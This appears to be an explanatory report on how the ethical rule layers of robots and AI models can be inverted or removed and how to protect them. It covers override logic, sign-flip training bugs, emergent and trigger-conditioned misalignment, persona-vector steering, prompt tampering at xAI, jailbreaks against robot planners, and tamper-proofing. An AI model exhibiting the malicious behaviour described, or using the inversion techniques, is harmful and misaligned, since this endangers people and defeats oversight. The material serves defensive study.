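If the override got stuck on, the robot would behave exactly as if someone had negated its permission test. Even a working override is risky. Suppose the operator turns it on to stop an attack on a convoy, and the convoy then drives up to a hospital. The governor withdraws its permission, but the override is still on and reverses this refusal, which enables the weapon next to the hospital.

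Arkin and colleagues also describe the stop as setting the permission to false, which would avoid this problem, and any working version should do it that way. One formula that keeps the two directions apart is

$$P = \lnot S \land \big(G \lor (K_1 \land K_2)\big)$$

where $P$ is the final permission, $S$ is the stop button, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the two keys. If the stop button sticks, the robot never fires. If both keys stick, it fires at everything the controller proposes, as it would with no governor. That is dangerous, but no single stuck switch can make the robot prefer forbidden targets. Leaving out the keys, as Arkin and colleagues suggest might be wise, reduces the formula to $\lnot S \land G$.

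It is unclear whether any military has used the governor. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers hand in such projects and get little or no feedback.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, the first version, from 2012, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It also listed coding errors and enemy cyber attacks among the possible causes of failure.

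The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires safeguards against tampering and cyber attack that suit the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by "unauthorized parties". A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break it off or ask the operator for further input. Operators need clear procedures for turning functions on and off, and the military must be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

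Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a person to approve each shot, and the policy doesn't prescribe an ethical governor or any other particular mechanism.

The directive covers some authorised changes too. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or missions have changed enough to take it outside the original approval. Adding a new class of human targets would probably require a review, but switching off one prohibition for a single mission might not, even though that could be enough for the weapon to bomb a funeral.

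In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive in a memo on military AI. The memo calls for systems that are controllable and protected from unauthorized interference, according to Edwards (2026) in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The same month, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* described a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had revised in April without an announcement. The doctrine envisages a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

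If the military moves to monitoring, the stop button becomes the main human control over each attack. Its effectiveness would then depend heavily on whether the operator has enough time and information to decide when to press it.

### When the customer wants the limits removed

The clearest recent dispute over such limits concerns a supplier's contract, not a governor. According to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the AI company Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company must allow any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump moved to bar every federal agency from using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Hegseth tried to have the company classed as a supply chain risk, a label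 meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems, and Anthropic sued.

Both positions have reasonable arguments. Elected governments and military commanders answer for the use of force, and a private company has no place in that chain. Arkin's design is built on this assumption, since military personnel operate the robot and hold both keys. On the other hand, the technology can be too unreliable for a lawful use, and the supplier may know this better than the customer. The limit also gives no protection against the customer's bad judgment if the customer alone decides what is lawful.

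A contract limit also depends on its wording. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". Under the 2012 definition, a system that picks targets and waits for a person to click "approve" would not count as one, however little time that person has to decide.

Better security would not settle this dispute, because none of the parties is an intruder. Passwords, tamper seals and two-key locks establish who is making a change, but not whether that person should have the authority to make it.

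Two officers with valid keys could lift the cemetery rule for a good reason, since a cultural site can lose its protection under the laws of war if the enemy fights from it. They could also lift it because they want to bomb a funeral. The change to the software is the same in both cases, and the robot cannot tell them apart. Arkin and colleagues would have lawyers review the override, but the robot may already have fired by then.

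## Have learned AI systems been inverted by small changes, and are robots that use them at risk?

The Bristol robots and Arkin's governor follow rules that programmers wrote in a known part of the code. Newer robots often rely on learned models for judgement, and the behaviour of those models depends on billions of numbers set by training. At least two learned systems have done the opposite of what they were designed to do after a small change, which was accidental in one case and deliberate in the other.

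### Two reversed objectives

The accident happened at OpenAI in 2019, while its researchers were training a language model to write text that people would like. People judged samples of the writing, a second model learned to predict their judgements, and the training program adjusted the language model to score well on those predictions. In simplified form, the program maximised

$$R = r - \beta D$$

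where $r$ is the predicted rating, $D$ measures how far the model's writing has moved from natural language, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts. Without the second term, a model can drift into strings of words that score well and mean nothing.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers recount that a reorganisation of their code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, because the program would have rewarded drift as well as bad writing. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty, and for that term the two errors seem to have cancelled:

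| What the program maximises | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| $r - \beta D$ | Fluent text that people like |
| $-r + \beta D$ | Gibberish |
| $-r - \beta D$ | Fluent text that people dislike as much as possible |

The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

Anyone who looked at the output would have noticed the problem, but the researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The raters presumably saw it happening, but they had no way to stop the program, and their honest low marks only trained it to write more of the same. The researchers suggested giving raters a way to halt training, like the cord that a Toyota worker can pull to stop the assembly line.

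The deliberate case came from a company that uses learned models to look for new medicines. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues explain that their software normally rewards a candidate molecule for predicted usefulness and penalises it for predicted toxicity. For a conference on the security risks of new technology, they turned the penalty into a reward. Within hours, the software had listed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The team did not make any of them.

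Only one of the two terms changed sign here, just as a robot's goal weight for the human could turn negative while its other weights stayed the same. The software could look for toxic molecules because its makers had taught it which ones to avoid. Vanderelst and Winfield worry that a robot's understanding of people could be misused in the same way.

In both cases, though, the sign was in ordinary code around the learned model. OpenAI's was in the training program, and Urbina's was in the program that scored the candidates.

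### A finished model has no such line

Once training ends, a language model no longer uses its reward formula, so adding a minus sign to the formula would change nothing unless somebody trained the model again. The trained model is a huge collection of weights, and nobody can point to the ones that make it honest. In that respect it is more like Moor's cash machine than an explicit ethical agent.

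Changing a model's character nevertheless takes much less work than the model's size suggests. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it a short round of extra training on 6,000 new examples. In each example, a user asks for help with a program, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*.

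Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known rate of misaligned answers, about 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. The fine-tuned GPT-4o was at most partially inverted, since it still answered most questions acceptably. The aggressive shell-game robot, by comparison, worked against its partner in every published run.

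Fine-tuning a model on bad advice must do more than remove its restraint. OpenAI has a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training, so it has little restraint to lose. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) gave this version a misalignment score of 7%, which came from a few narrow areas and not from general malice. After they fine-tuned it on bad advice, it became about as broadly malicious as the safety-trained version did after the same fine-tuning.

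Wang and colleagues think the fine-tuning made the model write like a particular kind of character. A model first learns to write by imitating an enormous amount of text, including the speech of villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes that advice more likely, and an easy way to do this is to make the model write more like somebody who would give it. The model then also picks up the rest of that character's behaviour.

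They support this with a tool that splits the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. Ten strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", responds mainly to speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed the malice in fine-tuned versions.

Training on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance also caused broad misalignment, so the examples did not have to be about code. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. A reasoning model also became misaligned when the team rewarded it for incorrect answers without showing it any examples, although a reward carries far less information than an example. The team concludes that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has some representation of it.

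### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then trained 12 models that anyone can download on insecure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. They asked one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun, while a version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship.

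Models that started out better aligned also tended to worsen more, though Schreiber and Goldstein caution that this may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

The size threshold probably applies to training on insecure code, not to harmful training in general. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of work by Turner and colleagues, models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. Turner's team also studied very small changes, down to a "rank-1" adjustment of a single table of weights, which adds the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table, choosing 10,000 numbers alters all 25 million entries. This adjustment is far larger than changing a minus sign, but tiny compared with the whole model.

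Most robots need a model that handles images as well as text. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tested one with only 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, then asked it unrelated questions. Another model scored the worst of three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment. The average was 71 for questions with images and 41 for text alone. With the smallest adjustment they tried, the averages were 39 and about 1, so a text-only test would have almost entirely missed the problem.

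These scores are not percentages of bad answers, and taking the worst of three raises them. The paper gives the same figure and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a different experiment in which only 10% of the data was harmful, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. The model answered questions and did not control a robot.

Still, fine-tuning can cause misalignment, and it is a routine step in putting a model on a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind can adapt its on-device model to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples. These are examples of arm movements, not bad advice, and there is no evidence that they cause misalignment.

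### Repairs that leave a trigger behind

The damage looks easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Using 120 examples of good health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training earlier instead. In their runs, models learned the task before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Stopping early helps a developer who wants to avoid misalignment, but it doesn't protect against someone who wants to cause it.

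Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models repaired this way can still give misaligned answers to some prompts. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to format its answers to the same questions as Python code, the rate rose to 25%. The rate with this instruction was still 22% for a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

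The trigger can be a harmless topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes for other dishes. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers nearly 9% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

A model also still misbehaved when a question resembled code after further training on as many as 10,000 examples of good conversation. This doesn't quite contradict the result with 120 examples, because those were secure code, which is closer to the original bad data. But it makes a clean score on the standard questions weak evidence of a repair. The Asimov robot with a minus sign in its "otherwise" rule had the same kind of fault, but an inspector could read the condition in its program.

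A single score can also hide which behaviour has changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares 104 fine-tuned models on eight separate behaviours. Models fine-tuned on two of the training sets gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but one set had increased discrimination and the other had increased deception, which is the change that matters most for a robot that advises people.

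### A sign inside the model

Anthropic published a method in 2025 that brings a single reversible number back. Researchers write a short description of a trait, such as malice, and software prompts the model to answer questions both with and without it. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, the difference between the average internal activity in the two sets of answers is a *persona vector*, a direction inside the model that corresponds to the trait. Adding a multiple of it while the model runs changes how strongly the trait appears:

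$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activity at some point in its calculations, $v$ is the persona vector and $\alpha$ is a number the operator chooses. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it, without any retraining.

If a company used this method with $\alpha = -2$ to suppress malice in a robot's language model, deleting the minus sign would make the robot more malicious than it would have been without the method. This is the closest equivalent in a learned model to the changed line in the shell game, and it would be possible only because the company had added the method as a safeguard.

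The two directions may not be equally strong, so the same number could suppress a trait completely but only partly induce it. Strong steering can also make a model incoherent, so Wang and colleagues, who steered GPT-4o in a similar way, limited the strength to keep incoherent answers to at most 10%. A robot whose plans no longer make sense is less dangerous than a competent opponent and much easier to notice. An attacker would also need access to the model's internals while it runs, which a customer who only sends it questions doesn't have.

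### What happened when xAI changed Grok's instructions

The easiest part of a language model to edit is the set of instructions it reads before each conversation. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI twice had to explain changes to these instructions for Grok, its chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X.

In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic, bypassing the company's review process. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor its answers around the clock.

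In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model. The update was active for 16 hours and added old instructions not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. The company said these instructions led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its values and to echo extremist users.

Neither incident was a full inversion. The May change imposed one response. The July instructions put tone ahead of restraint but did not mention Hitler or call for hatred, and the hateful content came from users. Both changes came from inside the company, and Vanderelst and Winfield worry about similar changes by owners and technicians. xAI could undo both by restoring the old text, which is much simpler than repairing a model with a hidden trigger.

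These are only the company's explanations, and xAI had an interest in presenting the incidents as small technical mistakes.

### Robots with a constitution

Some robots now use a language model as their planner. The model takes a request and a description of the surroundings, then calls simple functions such as "go to this room". Researchers have shown that people can make such robots behave dangerously with carefully worded requests.

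A *robot constitution* is a list of rules in ordinary language that such a robot is told to follow. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, generated many of these at Google DeepMind. They had one model edit photographs of homes and offices to make the scenes more dangerous, for example by adding a chainsaw to a table, and another write rules against what could go wrong, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Other programs merged the rules, searched for counterexamples and amended the rules accordingly.

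The team tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. Some questions are based on the edited photographs, others on US hospital records of injuries or on science fiction. The score is the percentage of answers that match people's judgements. The best constitution scored 84.3%, averaged over two tests. In one, the model answered normally. In the other, the researchers told it that its sense of good and bad was flipped, though it still had to obey its constitution.

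The second test is a direct experiment on inversion. If a model is normally right in a fraction $a$ of cases, and it reverses a fraction $f$ of its answers whether or not they were right, its score falls to $a(1-f) + (1-a)f$. The last column gives the estimate of $f$ from this formula.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal score | Score when told to flip | Estimated share of answers reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
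| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 74% |
| "You Decide" | 63 | 76.1% | 29.9% | 89% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 28% |
| 128 rules based on science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% | 6% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 9% |

A few sentences reversed about three quarters of the answers from a model with no constitution, but long constitutions prevented most of these reversals. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules need less moral interpretation. A model with good and bad reversed can still detect whether a robot has left a fenced area, but how it applies "do no harm" depends on how it interprets harm.

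The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of a constitution. Models without one had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, while models with one had to say whether it broke the rules, and the answer to that question is harder to invert. A real saboteur would also have no reason to tell the model to keep obeying its constitution. The best constitution is about as long as a short novel, so few owners would read it or notice a changed line.

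An empty constitution may be worse than none. In a small test with seven dangerous driving commands, a second copy of the model checked each command before the car could carry it out. With no constitution and some extra prompting, it caught all seven. With the same prompting and a constitution called "No Rules", it caught one. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the reason for the difference is clear enough. The second copy was checking only whether each command broke the constitution, and "No Rules" contained nothing to break. Someone who deletes the rules but leaves the check in place may also stop the model from using its own judgement.

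Google DeepMind has since extended the benchmark. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos of developing accidents and limits for a particular robot body, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm. Models given extra training on such limits outperformed all the leading models on these tests. This training moves some of the rules from the instructions into the model weights. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, ASIMOV-2.0 also showed that models understood danger better in text than in video, and that none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific body. A third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026. According to Parada, it tests whether a robot's planner refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

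Even unaltered models make many mistakes on such tasks. On another benchmark, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of the existing models it compared, Claude Opus 5.5, made completely correct decisions in 56.1% of single scenes and 61.5% of longer sequences. An answer can fail this test without being dangerous. But if robots gave wrong advice by mistake 40% of the time, the careful user from the earlier calculation would need about 3,700 encounters, instead of 120, to suspect a robot that also misled her in 5% of them.

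### A guard that never hears the user

RoboGuard puts the rules in a separate program between the planner and the robot. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe how it works:

1. Before the robot starts, a designer writes general rules and describes what the robot can do. The tested version had three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.
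2. While the robot runs, a second language model reads the robot's current map and works out what the rules mean there. It never sees the user's request, so nobody can talk it round that way.
3. It writes the result as logical conditions, for example that the robot must not enter a certain region.
4. An ordinary program checks the planner's proposal against those conditions. If the proposal meets them, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the program substitutes a plan that does.

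In simulation, requests designed to get past the planner's own training led to unsafe plans 92.3% of the time without the guard and 2.3% with it. In the hardest test, where the software writing the requests could see the guard's internal state, the rate was 5.2%. The robot still completed all its safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, the guard reduced unsafe plans from 100% to zero in 35 attempts, which covered seven kinds of harm in five wordings each. Even if all the attempts were independent, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 8%.

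Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the last step always produces a safe plan, where "safe" means only that the plan meets the logical conditions. If the second model writes the wrong conditions, the guard will enforce those. The model sometimes failed, for instance, to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, failures in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The guard also needs an accurate map, since it cannot protect a person who is missing from the map.

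### Which rules are easiest to remove or reverse?

Many robots will have rules in their instructions, their model weights and a separate guard. An edit has different effects in each place.

| Place | Who can edit it | If someone removes the rules | If someone reverses them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | The operator, or anyone who can change the text | The model falls back on its training, unless a check still refers only to the missing text | Often works, but the model's training and any specific rules resist it |
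| Model weights | The developer, a customer with fine-tuning access, or anyone with a downloaded copy | Fewer refusals, without general malice | Partial so far, and sometimes only in response to a trigger |
| Separate guard | Whoever configures or installs it | The planner's own refusals remain | Depends on whether the guard can impose a plan |

Instructions are the least secure part of these systems because editing them takes no expertise, but they are also the easiest part to inspect and restore. Changing the weights takes more skill and some computing time, and the change is much harder to detect.

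An owner could go a long time without noticing that the guard was missing. In the RoboGuard tests, the planner refused about 99% of plainly worded harmful requests even without the guard, so an owner who never tried to trick it would see hardly any difference.

If somebody reversed the guard by negating its final test, it would let unsafe plans through and replace safe ones, which the robot's owner would soon notice, as with the negated veto filter. But RoboGuard can also substitute a plan of its own, unlike a pure veto filter. If somebody instead changed "avoid hazardous areas" to its opposite, the second model might turn that into a condition that the robot must enter a hazardous area, and the checking program would then impose it. The second model's training might prevent this, just as specific rules and training limited the flip in the ASIMOV tests.

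Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but together hard to get through. The layers work together only if their holes are in different places. RoboGuard's tests used GPT-4o both as the planner and as the model inside the guard. The guard was kept separate from the user's words, but if a robot maker fine-tuned one shared model for both jobs and it became misaligned, the planner could propose something dangerous and the guard could fail to write the condition forbidding it.

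## What could protect an ethics layer from being changed?

Vanderelst and Winfield suggested that a manufacturer could protect a robot's ethical rules from hackers by encrypting them or by having the robot check them with a secure server before using them. They considered both methods feasible but doubted that either would deter the most determined attackers, who might steal the keys.

Encryption alone has another weakness: it hides a file without necessarily preventing changes to it. Suppose an encrypted file contains the weight on the human's outcome, $w_h = 1$. In the usual computer format for such numbers, 1 and −1 differ in a single bit. Some ciphers combine each bit $p$ of the file with a secret bit $k$:

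$$c = p \oplus k$$

Here $c$ is the encrypted bit, and $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match, so flipping $c$ also flips $p$. An attacker who knew where the file kept the weight could turn the ethical shell-game robot into the aggressive one by flipping one encrypted bit, without the key. Well-designed systems add a tag that reveals any change to the file, which protects the rules better than encrypting them does.

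The server check can fail in a different way. In the simplest version, the robot calculates a short fingerprint of its rules and sends it to the server, which compares it with the correct one. But an intruder who can rewrite the rules can probably also rewrite the program that calculates the fingerprint, so that it keeps sending the correct one.

### What should the robot do if the check fails?

In the 2016 version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield wrote that a failed check would disable the robot, but in the 2018 version it would disable only the ethics layer and leave the robot running. They do not explain the change, but it fits their later view that a robot without explicit ethics is harder to turn into a weapon.

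Most failed checks would probably be false alarms. Suppose a robot checks its rules once a day, the connection fails on one day in 1,000, and the daily chance that someone has altered the rules is one in a million. Then about 999 of every 1,000 failures come from the network, so the robot's response to a failed check mostly affects robots that nobody has tampered with. A designer could make the robot more lenient when it can't connect than when it finds altered rules, but an attacker could then avoid the check by blocking the connection.

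For the shell-game assistant, the two versions have the same result, because it had no destination of its own and would stand still without its ethics layer. The robot in the hole experiment did have a destination, so with only its ethics layer disabled, it would drive there and let the person fall into the hole.

Shutting down is the safer choice for a care robot that gives medicine reminders if it alerts nearby staff, who can take over. It is riskier for someone who lives alone, since nobody would learn that she had missed her insulin. If only the ethics layer stopped, the robot might still remind her, but it would have no rules for deciding when to call a care worker. A better fallback would be a simple fixed rule to report every missed dose until someone has inspected the robot, though she would lose some independence for a few days. A robot that is lifting or steadying a person should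 set them down safely before it shuts down.

A moving car is different because stopping takes time and space. At 108 km/h, a car that brakes at a steady 6 metres per second squared needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop, and a car that shuts down in the fast lane could easily cause a crash. Losing an ethical knob for the rest of the journey is a much smaller risk, since the knob matters only when a fatal crash is unavoidable. So the 2018 version is safer while the car is moving, as long as its ordinary collision avoidance still works. Once the car has parked, the 2016 version is safer, and the car should not start another journey until someone has checked it.

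Attackers can also exploit both versions. Under the 2018 version, they only have to make the check fail to remove a robot's ethics. Under the 2016 version, they can immobilise a whole fleet by taking down the server.

Mick Ashby's *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020) offers a third answer, which is to divide a robot's rules into modules and disable only the ability that a missing or invalid module governs. An armed robot that can drive would lose the use of its gun if its gun-law module were invalid, but could still drive away. Ashby also wants the robot to be able to enter a fail-safe mode, preserve the evidence and notify the manufacturer or the authorities. This is better than either version of the server check, though it doesn't settle what a car should do if its driving module fails at full speed.

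### Four ways to protect the program

Engineers have stronger tools than a simple server check, and they already use them in phones and other computers.

**Signed software** lets a robot confirm where its rules came from. The manufacturer calculates a fingerprint of the rules and signs it with a private key. The robot holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them, so taking a robot apart doesn't reveal how to sign new rules. Adding even one minus sign to the rules changes the fingerprint, so the old signature no longer matches. The robot should also reject versions older than the one it has, or an attacker could reinstall an older signed version with a known flaw.

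**Secure start-up** applies the same check in a chain. A small program in the chip's permanent memory checks the next program before running it, that program checks another, and so on up to the ethics layer. This catches anything someone replaced while the robot was off. It misses changes an intruder later makes to the working memory, so it gives little protection to a robot that runs for weeks without a restart.

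**Remote attestation** lets a server detect when a robot sends an old fingerprint. The server sends a random number, and a security chip in the robot signs it together with the fingerprints of all the programs the robot has loaded. The main processor cannot forge this signature, and the random number prevents an intruder from reusing an earlier answer. But attestation normally shows only what the robot loaded, so it too can miss later changes in memory.

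**Separate hardware** puts the ethics layer on its own chip between the controller and the motors, so an intruder in the main computer cannot rewrite or bypass the layer. Ashby suggests putting the highest-level laws in hardware so that nobody can hack them. That would also make them hard to correct, a serious drawback if the manufacturer later finds a mistake like the minus sign in the Asimov robot's "otherwise" rule.

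| Protection | Stops a dishonest manufacturer? | Stops an owner or technician? | Stops a hacker? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed software | No, it holds the key | Yes, except for settings they may change | Yes, unless he steals the key or alters the running program |
| Secure start-up | No | Yes, for stored programs | Yes, for stored programs |
| Remote attestation | Only if an outsider runs the server and knows the correct program | Detects unauthorised programs | Detects them if they were there at loading |
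| Separate hardware | No | Yes, unless they can replace the chip | Mostly, if he attacks from a distance |

A second signature might help a little against a dishonest manufacturer. The robot could accept new rules only if both the manufacturer and an independent inspector had signed them, so the manufacturer could no longer openly change the rules alone. But it would still build the chip that checks the signatures, and could secretly include a way around the check. An outside attacker would have to steal both keys. If he had a 1% chance of stealing each, and the two thefts were independent, he would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting both.

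### The right program with the wrong data

All four methods protect programs, but an intact ethics layer can still do harm if someone feeds it false information. The shell game is a clear example. Suppose an intruder swapped the label that told the assistant which button was correct and left the code alone. The ethical robot would then try to keep its partner away from the button that was actually correct:

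| Partner starts towards | Ethical formula, true label | Ethical formula, swapped label | Aggressive formula, true label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct button | Does nothing | Points to the wrong button | Points to the wrong button |
| Wrong button | Points to the correct button | Does nothing | Does nothing |

The last two columns are identical. The signature would still be valid and the server would detect no problem, yet the partner would lose every game. To prevent this, the designers would also have to authenticate the messages that carry the label, and the robot would need a way to detect false labels, such as comparing them with its own sensor readings or the results of earlier games.

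### What a proof covers

A signature shows who approved the rules but not whether they lead to good choices, which formal verification can help check. Dennis and colleagues ran a model checker on their version of the ethics layer. With 16 combinations of outcomes for each of four actions, there were 16⁴, or 65,536, cases, and the layer followed its priorities in all of them. A few dozen laboratory runs could not show that much.

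The proof takes those priorities as given. It shows that the layer puts humans before robots if someone has programmed it to, and the same method could show that an inverted layer follows inverted priorities.

It also doesn't guarantee a good result in the world. In the five-by-five grid, one simulated human never fell into the hole, but the other fell in about 72% of the time. The robot always moved first to a far corner near its goal, which put the hole between it and the second human. The layer could not save her from there, so it had not broken its rules. The guarantee that Dennis and colleagues proved about rescues also covers only what the robot *believes*, so if its sensor data were false, the guarantee could hold even though she fell.

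A proof also does not show which program a robot is running. This one covered a Java rewrite of the original Python layer. Engineers could close this gap by verifying the actual program, signing that version and using remote attestation to confirm that the robot has loaded it. This is realistic for a small evaluation step, but not for a whole robot. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes full verification of a complete, complex system as unrealistic and says that parts that learn are likely to be particularly difficult.

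Some kinds of verification would not detect an inversion. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, describe a method for checking rules that work with degrees of risk. It turns the rules into a network and searches for four faults: missing rules, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundancy. If a robot has one rule to call a care worker when the risk is high and another to record the event when the risk is low, swapping the two actions creates none of these faults. Someone also has to compare the rules with what people want from the robot, which engineers call validation.

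A simple safeguard against accidental inversion would be to have the robot solve a few problems with known answers each time it starts, as many cryptographic devices do. In the four-action example with the hole, the correct answer is to move ahead and to the right, bumping into the person, and an inverted layer would choose something else. A hacker could rewrite this test as well, so it would mainly catch mistakes.

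### Can inspectors read rules that attackers can't reach?

Charisi and colleagues argue that regulators need to read a robot's ethical rules to decide whether the rules meet a standard. They imagine a common format for such rules, an "Ethics Markup Language", which might be based on XML (a widely used way of writing structured text). The robot would carry the rules in a form the regulator could access, and the manufacturer would have to secure them against hackers.

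Winfield helped write that proposal, but the 2018 shell-game paper uses an XML-like script as its example of a format that puts a robot at risk. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because permission to read a file is separate from permission to change it. A signature leaves the text readable by everyone and still reveals any edit. Encryption also hides the rules from inspectors who lack the key, which is another reason to prefer signatures.

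Some conflict remains, because people can exploit rules they understand without changing them. Charisi and colleagues describe children who learn that driverless cars slow down near them and make a game of it. The delays might annoy passengers so much that somebody eventually disables the safeguard. Publishing every threshold would make such games easier. But the children in this example don't need documents, because they would probably work out the rule within an afternoon.

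A readable file is also no use to an inspector if the robot doesn't follow it. A manufacturer could hand over one script and run a different program, a deception much like Volkswagen's. The inspector would need a fingerprint of the software on the robot, and would still have to test some robots bought in ordinary shops. How a robot reaches its decisions may be harder to inspect than its rules, because Charisi and colleagues expect manufacturers to treat that method as confidential.

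Ashby would have independent authorities, rather than manufacturers, publish each country's laws as signed modules that all robots there would use. The authorities could then send corrections even to robots whose makers had gone out of business. He cites Android, Google's phone system, as a warning. Google left updates to the phone makers, and 87% of devices were insecure in 2015.

Central modules would also help settle who is to blame. In Ashby's example, a self-driving car enters India and hits a cow to avoid a dog. If the car had failed to load the Indian traffic rules, the manufacturer might be liable. If it had loaded them but the rule about cows had too low a priority, the manufacturer would not be liable. But anyone who stole the authority's signing key could invert every robot in the country with one update, whereas today an attacker would have to break into each manufacturer separately.

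### A flight recorder for robots

If someone does alter a robot, investigators will want to know when it happened and what the robot did afterwards. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for a recorder like those in aircraft. The recorder would store sensor readings, movements, commands and decisions with the date and time. Data would flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder could not affect the robot's behaviour.

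The draft leaves out the information that would be most useful for detecting inversion. It has an optional field for the robot's decision, with a code and perhaps a short reason such as "obstacle detected", but no field for the ethical rules in force or the desirability values of the actions that the robot rejected. Yet Charisi and colleagues had called the internal state of the ethical governor crucial in their earlier proposal.

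In the case of the aggressive shell-game robot, an ordinary record would show only that the robot pointed left, which could be help or sabotage. A record of all five values would show that the robot had given its lowest value, about −1, to pointing the player to the correct button. Manufacturers could store these values, and a fingerprint of the rules, in a field that the draft leaves for their own use.

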